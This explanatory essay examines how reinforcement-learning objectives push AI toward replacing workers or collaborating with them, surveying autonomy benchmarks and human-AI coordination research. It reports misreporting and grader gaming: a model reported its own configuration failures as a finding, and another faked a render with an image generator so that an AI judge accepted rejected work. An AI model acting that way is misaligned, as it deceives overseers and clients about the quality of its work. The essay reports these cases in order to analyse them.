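| A simulated client answers | −0.26 | +0.77 |

The formula is the same in both rows, but training discourages asking questions in the first row and encourages it in the second. The pressure to work alone therefore comes from what the designers put into the environment and what the grader checks.

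Explaining the work or leaving a decision open for somebody else also earns no reward. A note to the program's next maintainer doesn't change whether the program passes its tests, and if the model can only write a limited amount of text per attempt, the note takes up room the model could use for another try. Later training on human preferences can bring such habits back, but a model that has only practiced finishing alone may well leave its work in a state that a weaker partner can't take over.

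### Simulated offices

Companies have started selling these environments. Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, builds simulations of real work and sells them to the leading AI labs, but doesn't train models itself. In a simulation, a model might have to add a feature to an application or reorganize a codebase. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that the simulations include email inboxes, Slack, code editors and browsers, and quotes co-founder Tamay Besiroglu comparing building them to "creating a very boring video game."

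In the company's launch announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say the goal of the environments is "the full automation of the economy." They measure the market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labor, but say current models are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning to capture most of it. The three founders also consider full automation inevitable, though they did not expect it soon. In 2025, Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years to train agents for any computer-based job, and the other two thought 20 to 30.

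Mechanize shows what some developers want from this kind of training, but not what the training must lead to. A company that expected to make its money from assistants could build the same inbox, add a simulated employee and grade what the model and the employee get done together. Mechanize's announcement lists "coordinating with others" among the abilities the company wants to simulate, so its environments may eventually include colleagues. But learning to coordinate with colleagues can also help a model take over one of their jobs.

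The company also advertises for software engineers, while its current focus is automating software engineering. Writing tasks and graders is new work for people, the kind that raises demand for labor in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework. It's unusual, though, because its product is used to automate other tasks.

### Why unaided work matters to an employer

To replace a worker, an employer needs an AI model that can finish the work unaided. A model that needs correcting every ten minutes still requires a person to correct it, however fast it works in between.

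Suppose a job consists of 20 consecutive steps, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 0.95^20 = 36 percent of jobs correctly. That rises to 82 percent of jobs if it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and to 98 percent of jobs at 99.9 percent. If an employer keeps a person to correct the mistakes, going from 95 to 99 percent per step saves less than one correction per job on average. But an employer who wants to do without that person gets a system that usually works instead of one that usually fails. Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards the final result, so it trains the model to complete the whole job correctly.

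This is a good argument that the objective makes replacement feasible, but a weaker one that replacement will follow, because people can also direct agents that work unaided for long periods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, but they still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. Because an agent that can work alone for a day doesn't need constant attention, one researcher can supervise several projects.

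As with the consultancy's reports, the company may then want more researchers or fewer, depending on how much more research it wants. The word "intern" suggests that the system is taking over tasks done by junior researchers.

### How much can AI finish alone?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy with a "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months by 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now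 reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace holds, horizons will reach 40 hours, a full working week, in about two months.

The estimates are noisy because long tasks are scarce and few people have been willing to complete them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on the older tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these hours are the time a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would need. An experienced employee would often need less. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

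The largest qualification is that a time horizon usually refers to success half the time, and few employers would hand over a job at that success rate. OpenAI's November follow-up to its research report measured agents on work assigned by its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

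The horizon is much shorter at a stricter standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons OpenAI and Google measured internally, at 80 percent success, with an extrapolation from METR's data. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

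Part of this gap probably comes from comparing different models, since the ratios drop to 33 and 41 when Naam uses the same models on both sides. Employees may also ask for things nobody could do, which lowers an agent's success rate on real work, while benchmarks rarely include impossible tasks. Even so, a system that can do half of the three-hour tasks, and reliably do only the twelve-minute ones, needs someone to check which of the longer tasks it failed.

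The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The projects are worth over $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project is self-contained. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

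When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, by the summer of 2026. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1 percent for July.) The success rate had risen sixfold in less than a year, but 202 projects still fell below professional standard. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full $150 each time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of around $580 for human work. A client would also have had to pay someone to identify the acceptable projects.

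The results are much better on office documents. OpenAI's GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets and presentations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2026) found that the best models were approaching experts in quality and improving roughly linearly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional 70.9 percent of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result in detail.

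On the Remote Labor Index, the same GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Length is unlikely to explain the difference from *GDPval*, since *GDPval* tasks take an expert seven hours on average and success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models quickly finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time game, which a professional does quickly. The kind of work matters more there than the number of hours, so a 27-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how much of an animator's work a model can do.

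More recent GDPval results are less informative about how models compare with people. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks models by Elo score, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857. With a nine-point gap, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 51 percent of comparisons between the two.

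Even a perfect score on either test would not amount to automating an occupation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Before a task begins, someone has already talked to the client, worked out what they want and gathered the right files.

Researchers at Epoch AI, where Mechanize's founders used to work, tried models on their own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65 percent of the criteria the researchers would apply to an employee, and that the researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on all of the tasks. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good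 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard.

However, Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task that AI masters, it will keep showing that AI can't do the job, even as workers have less of the job left to do.

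### Checkable tasks first

Epoch's models did better at clearly defined work such as data analysis than at work that called for judgment. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can check a program or a sum far more easily than it can check a research plan. If AI learns the checkable part of a job first, it could raise the value of the people who do the rest.

Suppose a software project takes five hours of coding and five hours of deciding what to build and judging whether it works for the client. AI takes over the coding at negligible cost. Someone who used to finish one project in ten hours now finishes two. If the price of a project stays the same, each hour of judgment brings in twice as much as an hour of work did before. If competition halves the price, each hour brings in the same as before.

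Coding and mathematics are among the easiest kinds of work to check, and they are also hard to learn and well paid. Based on Autor and Thompson's finding, automating such expert work should open programming to more people and lower its wages. A programmer with good judgment might do well, but they now compete for the remaining work with people who have good judgment and never learned to program. How hard a task is to check therefore helps predict whether people will keep doing it for now, but doesn't reliably predict what it will pay.

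There is some evidence that AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code without external tools, although a computer can score that test too. Epoch AI suggests this may be because labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on working without tools. If so, fast improvement depends on training for a task as well as being able to score it automatically, and developers choose which tasks to train for. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could easily have missed a speedup there.

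Models' judgment also lags in METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

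Developers could try to get around the problem by having an AI do the grading. The Center for AI Safety's results show how this can go wrong. Its researchers built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and they tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models' overall success rate. They then ran it on newer models:

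| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 43 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 45 of 240 |

People had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. A reviewer can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, and the judge is no better at using that software than the agents it grades. If a developer used such a judge as the reward, more than half of the reinforcement for passing would go to work that people had rejected, and the AI would learn to make more fake pictures.

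The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which may be enough for some training. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same task, so a grader that scores every attempt too high does less damage than one that scores fakes above genuine attempts.

AI has still progressed quickly on work without good graders. Hardly any project in the Remote Labor Index comes with an automatic test, yet success rates there rose sixfold. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) used over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers to study more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. It found gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks, and little sign of the sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks that one would expect if training helped only where a grader existed.

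Those gains need not come from reinforcement learning, since larger pretraining runs and better tools also help with many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so their finding doesn't extend to all work. Still, it counts against the idea that tasks are safe from AI if they are hard to check. On this evidence, how easily tasks can be checked affects the order in which AI takes them over and how fast, and people who specialize in the hard-to-check ones may have years or only months before AI gets good at them.

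### What Go players learned

Training without human examples can also produce systems that people learn from, a benefit that doesn't depend on AI leaving some tasks to people. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and free programs based on the same method soon let any player study with a superhuman opponent.

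Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They had a strong Go program estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and they rated a decision as better when the difference was smaller. Players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved.

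The study has no comparison group of players who went without AI, and it uses a Go program to grade people who had been studying with Go programs. But such programs beat every human, so players whose moves become more like the programs' are very likely playing better.

The top customer support agents could learn little from the tool, which had learned from them. Go programs that learned by self-play found moves that the best players did not know, so even experts could learn from them. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the information overlap was low. Reinforcement learning can produce knowledge that experts lack because its objective isn't to match what people already do.

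Professional Go players kept their work for a different reason. Tournaments forbid players to consult a program, and the public wants to watch people play. A company that needs good decisions about inventory or loans has no such rule. It can let its staff learn from the AI, but using the AI's decisions directly is usually cheaper once the AI is reliable enough.

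## Are systems trained to succeed alone worse partners?

Researchers can test whether practicing alone makes a model a worse partner by training two systems on the same task. They train one to do well alone or with copies of itself and the other to do well with a different partner, then compare how well each performs when it has to share the work with a partner.

### Cooking with strangers

Programs trained only by playing against themselves have beaten human experts at Go and at the video game Dota. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that this training works because the games are competitive. An opponent's mistake helps the program, but a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of the paper's toy examples, a program that plans for a perfect opponent gets 7 points instead of 3 when the opponent makes a mistake,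 while a program that plans for a perfect partner gets 1 point instead of 8 when the partner does.

The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. All the AI agents trained to maximize the team's points, but with different partners. One trained with copies of itself and another with a population of similar agents. The third trained with a model that imitated human players, which the researchers built by recording about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens.

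Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent that had trained with the imitation of a person scored higher than the other two in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The other agents had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen, the agent trained with copies of itself only ever used the top pot, so it stood waiting there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it would only go around one way and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

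The difference was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people figured out the agents' habits and worked around them. If so, the self-trained agents were worse partners than their scores indicate.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the agent trained with the imitation of a person saw a wider range of situations, because the imitation behaved erratically. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested checking it by training a single agent in many different kitchens.

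### The most accurate adviser

Many AI systems at work give advice and leave the decision to a person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model someone who either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and works out the answer. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β. Working out the answer takes effort worth λ, and the person gets it right with probability a. The person should accept the recommendation if the AI's confidence is at least

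a − λ / (1 + β)

The threshold is 75 percent if the person is always right (a = 1), effort subtracts half a point, and a mistake subtracts one point.

Suppose one model has a 74 percent chance of being right on each of 100 cases and reports that confidence every time. The person ignores it, solves every case and earns 50 points. A second model is right 95 percent of the time on half the cases and can only guess on the others, so its overall accuracy is 72.5 percent. The person accepts its recommendations on the 50 cases it handles well, which earns 45 points on average, and solves the rest for 25. The team therefore averages 70 points with the less accurate model, compared with 50 with the more accurate one.

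To see whether training could produce such a model, Bansal and colleagues compared two objectives. The usual objective applies the same penalty as pretraining, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The other maximizes the team's expected score under the rules above. They trained two kinds of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital.

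The team's expected score rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though accuracy usually fell somewhat. But the score the team would actually have earned, counting each decision as right or wrong, fell in 9, including all 8 on real data. For the simpler model of hospital deaths, the expected score rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while the actual score fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The two scores can diverge because the expected score gives a model extra credit for being more confident when it is right, even though the added confidence doesn't help someone who has already accepted the answer.

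The mismatch wasn't due entirely to the training method, because an exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data also produced it when maximizing the expected score. When the search maximized the actual score instead, it found better teammates than the most accurate model on four of the six datasets. The joint objective based on expected score mostly failed to find these teammates.

On one set of credit data, the model trained for the team's benefit had low confidence in every case and left all the work to the person. Its accuracy dropped from 73 to 48 percent, and the team's actual score fell from 0.58 to 0.50, which is what the person would have scored alone. A joint objective can therefore give people work without making them more productive. The "person" in the experiment was a formula, so the results can't show how real advisers and decision-makers would have behaved.

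### Chess with a weaker partner

In "hand and brain" chess, played in teams of two, one player (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) decides which piece of that type to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often names a piece that suits a weaker partner, even if it isn't objectively best.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, trained a chess engine to make this kind of adjustment. They started with Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, and paired it with Maia, which imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In their tag-team version of the game, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the two can't consult. They trained a copy of Leela further on tag-team games, then teamed it with one Maia against ordinary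 Leela and another Maia.

The retrained engine's team won more than half of the points in the tag-team game, though the same engine took only 12.5 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. Both teams had the same junior player, so the team with the weaker expert won. A second engine needed no retraining and looked two moves ahead while allowing for the coin tosses. It took 66.5 percent of the points in the tag-team game and 14 percent in ordinary chess.

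However, the retrained engine doesn't seem to have won by helping its partner with the next move, since Hamade and colleagues found no such effect. Instead, they found that it set traps for the Maia on the other team and that its earlier moves steered the game in a favorable direction. Ordinary office work has no opposing team with a junior member to trap, so some of this advantage would not carry over.

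The retrained engine's skill was also tied to a particular partner. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine they had weakened to the same strength. The look-ahead engine did better with unfamiliar partners. It won clearly with 18 of 23 models that each imitated one human player, although its typical share of the points fell to 53 percent. No human took part in any of these games.

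### Tandem training of language models

Suppose two models have to prove together that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2. The stronger one could start with induction, which many students learn at school, or with generating functions, a more advanced technique. Working alone, it succeeds 90 percent of the time with generating functions and 85 percent with induction. When a weaker model writes half of the proof, the success rate is 40 percent with generating functions and 80 percent with induction. Training the stronger model on solo results would favor generating functions, while training it on joint results would favor induction.

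West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, turned this idea into a training method based on the chess experiments:

1. The stronger model and a weaker one read the same problem and the text so far.
2. At the start of each new word, a coin toss decides which of them writes it.
3. An automatic check of the final answer gives the whole text one reward.
4. Training adjusts the stronger model to make successful texts more likely, and never changes the weaker one.

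The stronger model is rewarded only if its partner can continue from what it wrote without getting the answer wrong, so nobody has to define what a clear explanation looks like.

The first test used grade-school math problems and two versions of Llama 2, which was already an old model at the time. The stronger version solved 39 percent of the problems and the weaker one 24 percent. The stronger version had learned to put its calculations in double angle brackets, a notation its partner didn't use. The brackets appeared in 99 percent of its answers before tandem training and had disappeared after 20 updates. When West and colleagues trained the same model with the same rewards on texts it had written alone, it still used the brackets in 99 percent of its answers. If the weaker model wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the stronger one switched from English to that language.

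The model's accuracy fell to about 30 percent during tandem training. The basic training method probably caused much of this drop, since accuracy also fell from 40 to 34 percent when the model trained alone. With a version of the method that also learned from failed attempts and gave less weight to the weaker model's words, accuracy stayed at around 40 percent and the brackets still disappeared.

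The brackets are convenient to study because a program can count them, but dropping them isn't the same as explaining something well. Simple imitation of the weaker model may also explain part of the result, because training in the main experiments made all the words in a successful text more likely, including those the weaker model had written.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by updating the stronger model only on its own words. They also used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and much harder problems from mathematics competitions. Both partners started as the same model, and one stayed frozen while the other trained, so the gap in ability developed only during training. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same problems with the ordinary group-relative method, in which the copy wrote every word itself.

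The partners switch between words because, with longer turns, a model can learn to avoid handing over control. For example, if they switched only at the end of a sentence, the stronger model could keep control by never finishing one. Formulas can also run for a long time without a new word, so the software tosses the coin again after about 32 tokens without one.

In the final test, the partners took turns writing whole steps of reasoning, which is closer to how people share work. Each score below is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four sets of problems. The last column is the score with the partner divided by the score working alone.

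| Training | Alone | Taking turns with the weaker model | Share of solo score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped as early as tandem | 53.14 | 50.60 | 95.2% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for drifting from the weaker model | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% |

The tandem-trained model did about as well alone as the ordinary one. With a partner, its score fell by almost nothing, while the ordinary model's fell by about 3 points. The second row makes it unlikely that the tandem model is a better partner just because it trained for fewer steps. The method in the third row takes less compute to keep a model close to its partner, but it works only by making the model worse at mathematics. Tandem training is slower because two models have to run at once, but it took only 9.4 hours to reach its best version, compared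 with 7.8 for ordinary training.

The two models also wrote differently. The ordinarily trained model used more headings, bold labels and horizontal lines. The tandem-trained model used more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "This gives", and its next word was easier for the weaker model to predict.

This is the cleanest evidence so far that the training objective affects how well others can use a model's work. The starting model, problems, grader and update rule were the same, and only the authorship of the practice texts changed. But the effect is modest. The two team scores differ by 2.3 points, which is about the margin of error of each score. A more sensitive test, which compares the models problem by problem on three of the four sets, makes chance an unlikely explanation (p = 0.01). When the partners switched at random instead of strictly alternating, the tandem model's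 lead with eight attempts shrank from 3.1 points to 1.6.

The 99.8 percent figure means only that the weaker partner did almost no harm. Neither team did better than its stronger member alone, so an employer who cared only about correct answers would have no reason to pay for the weaker one. An employer might still want a person to check the work or take legal responsibility for it, and a model whose reasoning is easy to continue is probably also easier to check.

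The weaker partner was also a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model, with the same training and writing style. The chess engine lost its advantage when paired with a partner of equal strength but a different style, and a human colleague differs far more from a language model than Stockfish does from Maia. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with models that imitate people at particular skill levels, as Maia does in chess, but say that no comparably good imitations exist for general language tasks.

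### Rewarding what a model adds

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 ordinary language models on mazes and found that models that do very well alone do worse even when they work with an identical copy of themselves.

Models that do worse with a partner may be failing at coordination rather than reasoning. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separated the two by giving a single model both halves of the information that two partners would normally have to share, so it had to combine the halves but had nobody to coordinate with. Across eleven models, 80 to 86 percent of the total performance loss came from coordination. Changing only the instructions recovered a substantial part of it, so developers can fix some of what solo training leaves out without changing the training objective.

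Training for the team can bring larger gains when the partners are strong. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) placed a mid-sized model in a group with three larger, frozen models and rewarded it for the group's answer instead of its own. It became the best collaborator in 21 of 24 combinations of task and working method, and raised the group's score by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average. Rewarding the model for its own answers sometimes made it better on its own but made the group worse. In a separate comparison across five pools of models, how well a model scored on its own was mostly unrelated to how much it helped a group.

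Feng and colleagues define a model's contribution as

contribution = group's score with the model − group's score without it

The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so it cancels out when training compares several attempts at the same question. Rewarding the group's result therefore trains the model to maximize its own contribution.

Rewarding an AI for what it adds to a team doesn't protect anyone else's contribution. Suppose a mechanic finds 70 of 100 faults alone and 95 with an AI, but the AI would also find 95 alone. The AI adds 25 faults to the team's total, and the mechanic adds none. If the AI found only 80 alone and the two still found 95 together, the AI would still add 25, but the mechanic would add 15. The objective rewards both outcomes equally, although they have very different consequences for the mechanic's job.

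### Back to the kitchen

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) ran the test that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. It trained agents only with copies of themselves, but in many different computer-generated kitchens. The agents worked well with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen. Training with copies is therefore less of a problem than it appeared in 2019. In a single kitchen, two copies can settle on a private routine, such as always using the top pot, but it is useless in a kitchen with a different layout.

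Varied partners still seem to help on top of that. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a group of agents across many kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them, including early versions that still played badly. In games with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored higher than five other agents, one of which had trained with copies of itself across many kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But the new agent was also trained to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, and its scores with other agents dropped without that training. Varied partners therefore can't explain all of the improvement, especially since an earlier attempt to combine them with varied kitchens did not produce good results.

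None of these later agents trained on recordings of people, so the partner in training doesn't have to be human or even a close imitation, but it may need to react as people do. People change how they play in response to the AI, while simulated partners usually don't. But two agents that adapt to each other during training tend to develop signals that mean nothing to anyone else. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training in stages. It first trains a set of partners to adapt to simple, fixed agents, then freezes these partners and trains the final agent with them. In a version of Overcooked where the cooks have to settle on one of three salads without talking, this agent succeeded more often with 25 human partners than one trained with an existing method.

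In larger teams, training with varied partners may not be enough. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) gave their agent extra reward for steering the team toward patterns of play that had worked well before. In a study with 30 participants, in kitchens with two people and one AI, it did better than agents trained mainly on a variety of partners. Even in two-player games, results differ a lot between methods of partner training. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that people earned 22 to 47 percent more points with its agent than with one from an earlier method that also uses a population of simulated partners. Knowing that an agent was trained with a partner is therefore not enough to predict how well it will work with people.

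Most research in this area still tests agents with simulated partners, because they are cheaper than human participants. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the agents that do best with simulated partners also do best with people, and plans a study with 100 participants to find out. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with pairs of agents. The agents that scored higher with unfamiliar AI partners were not reliably the ones people preferred.

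Even a good score with real people can be misleading. In the Overcooked games of *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the cooking alone. Its human partners tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, which made no visible difference to the team's score. None of these experiments measured hiring or wages, and a team's score is a poor substitute for those measures when the AI could have achieved most of it without the person.

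## Can AI be trained directly to help a person?

Both cooks in Overcooked know that the team wants soup, but an AI helping someone at work often doesn't know exactly what that person wants. The most common way of training chat assistants gives the AI little reason to find out.

Suppose a rater in reinforcement learning from human feedback is comparing two replies to someone who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One is a complete program that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words such as "the". The other asks which splitting method the person prefers. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated two replies of this kind for helpfulness and scored the complete program higher. But the simulated user had never asked for the extra changes, and the program was still wrong after the user objected to them.

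*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. Training an assistant to produce single replies that raters score highly discourages it from asking questions or hedging when a request is unclear, and can reward replies that only look helpful. The problem arises because the rater sees so little of the conversation. A rater who read all of it could reward a question that saved the user an hour, so human feedback doesn't have to discourage questions.

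### A goal only the person knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping. A person and an AI act in the same environment and get the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. Training adjusts the assistant to raise their joint return:

J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ at the second, and so on. Each reward depends on the current situation, the person's action, the assistant's action and the goal, which the assistant can't see. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a point earned at step 100 is worth 0.37 of a point earned at step 1. E is the average over possible goals and chance events.

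The assistant has to infer the person's goal from what they do. Fooling the person doesn't increase its reward, because the reward depends on their actual goal and not on their approval.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The player sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the AI assistant sees only the blocks and what the player does with them. The pair gains a point for each correct block, whoever places it, and loses one for each wrong block. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant can't try them all.

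If the assistant is 60 percent sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 90 percent, it earns 0.8. The assistant should therefore start with work it is sure about, such as digging out the foundation the player has outlined, and meanwhile learn from the player's next moves how high the walls should go.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero, which extends the chess and Go program AlphaZero, separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts the blueprint and the player's next action, and the program uses those predictions to look several moves ahead. The table shows the results with a simulated player that imitates people.

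| Assistant | Share of house completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Both assistants had the same joint objective, so the objective alone doesn't make a useful helper. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the standard assistant only for its own blocks, it improved slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the player from building so it can place more blocks itself.

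They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in a way similar to language models. The first learned to predict the player's actions from 10,000 simulated games, as in pretraining. The second had the same pretraining and was then fine-tuned to imitate an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated player needed 245 actions when building alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one and 179 with AssistanceZero. The player completed about 90 percent of the house in each case.

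The objective may not explain all of this large difference. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help, while AssistanceZero could practice with a simulated player and learn from its mistakes. The experiment also didn't include an assistant trained on human feedback, because raters would struggle to judge a single move such as a step to the left. So it doesn't test the claim that assistance games improve on training with human feedback.

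Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Players particularly liked how it handled corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

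### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

A conversation has no blueprint to check each sentence against. Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply for how well the conversation goes afterward:

1. The model writes a reply.
2. A simulated user, who has a goal that the model can't see, continues the conversation with it for a few turns.
3. The software scores the whole conversation and repeats the simulation to get an average.
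4. Training makes replies with higher averages more likely.

The score has three parts:

score = success at the task − length penalty + engagement

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In the word-splitting example, neither reply is rewarded for success at first, because one contains an incorrect program and the other is only a question. Two turns later, the question has led to a correct program, so it gets the higher reward.

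Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users. Training raised the share of hard math problems it solved from 11.0 to 16.5 percent, and the share of its programs that were correct from 9.3 to 13.0 percent. Telling the original model to ask questions, without further training, raised these figures to 12.5 and 11.0 percent. Engagement scores rose the most, but they are less convincing because engagement was part of the reward.

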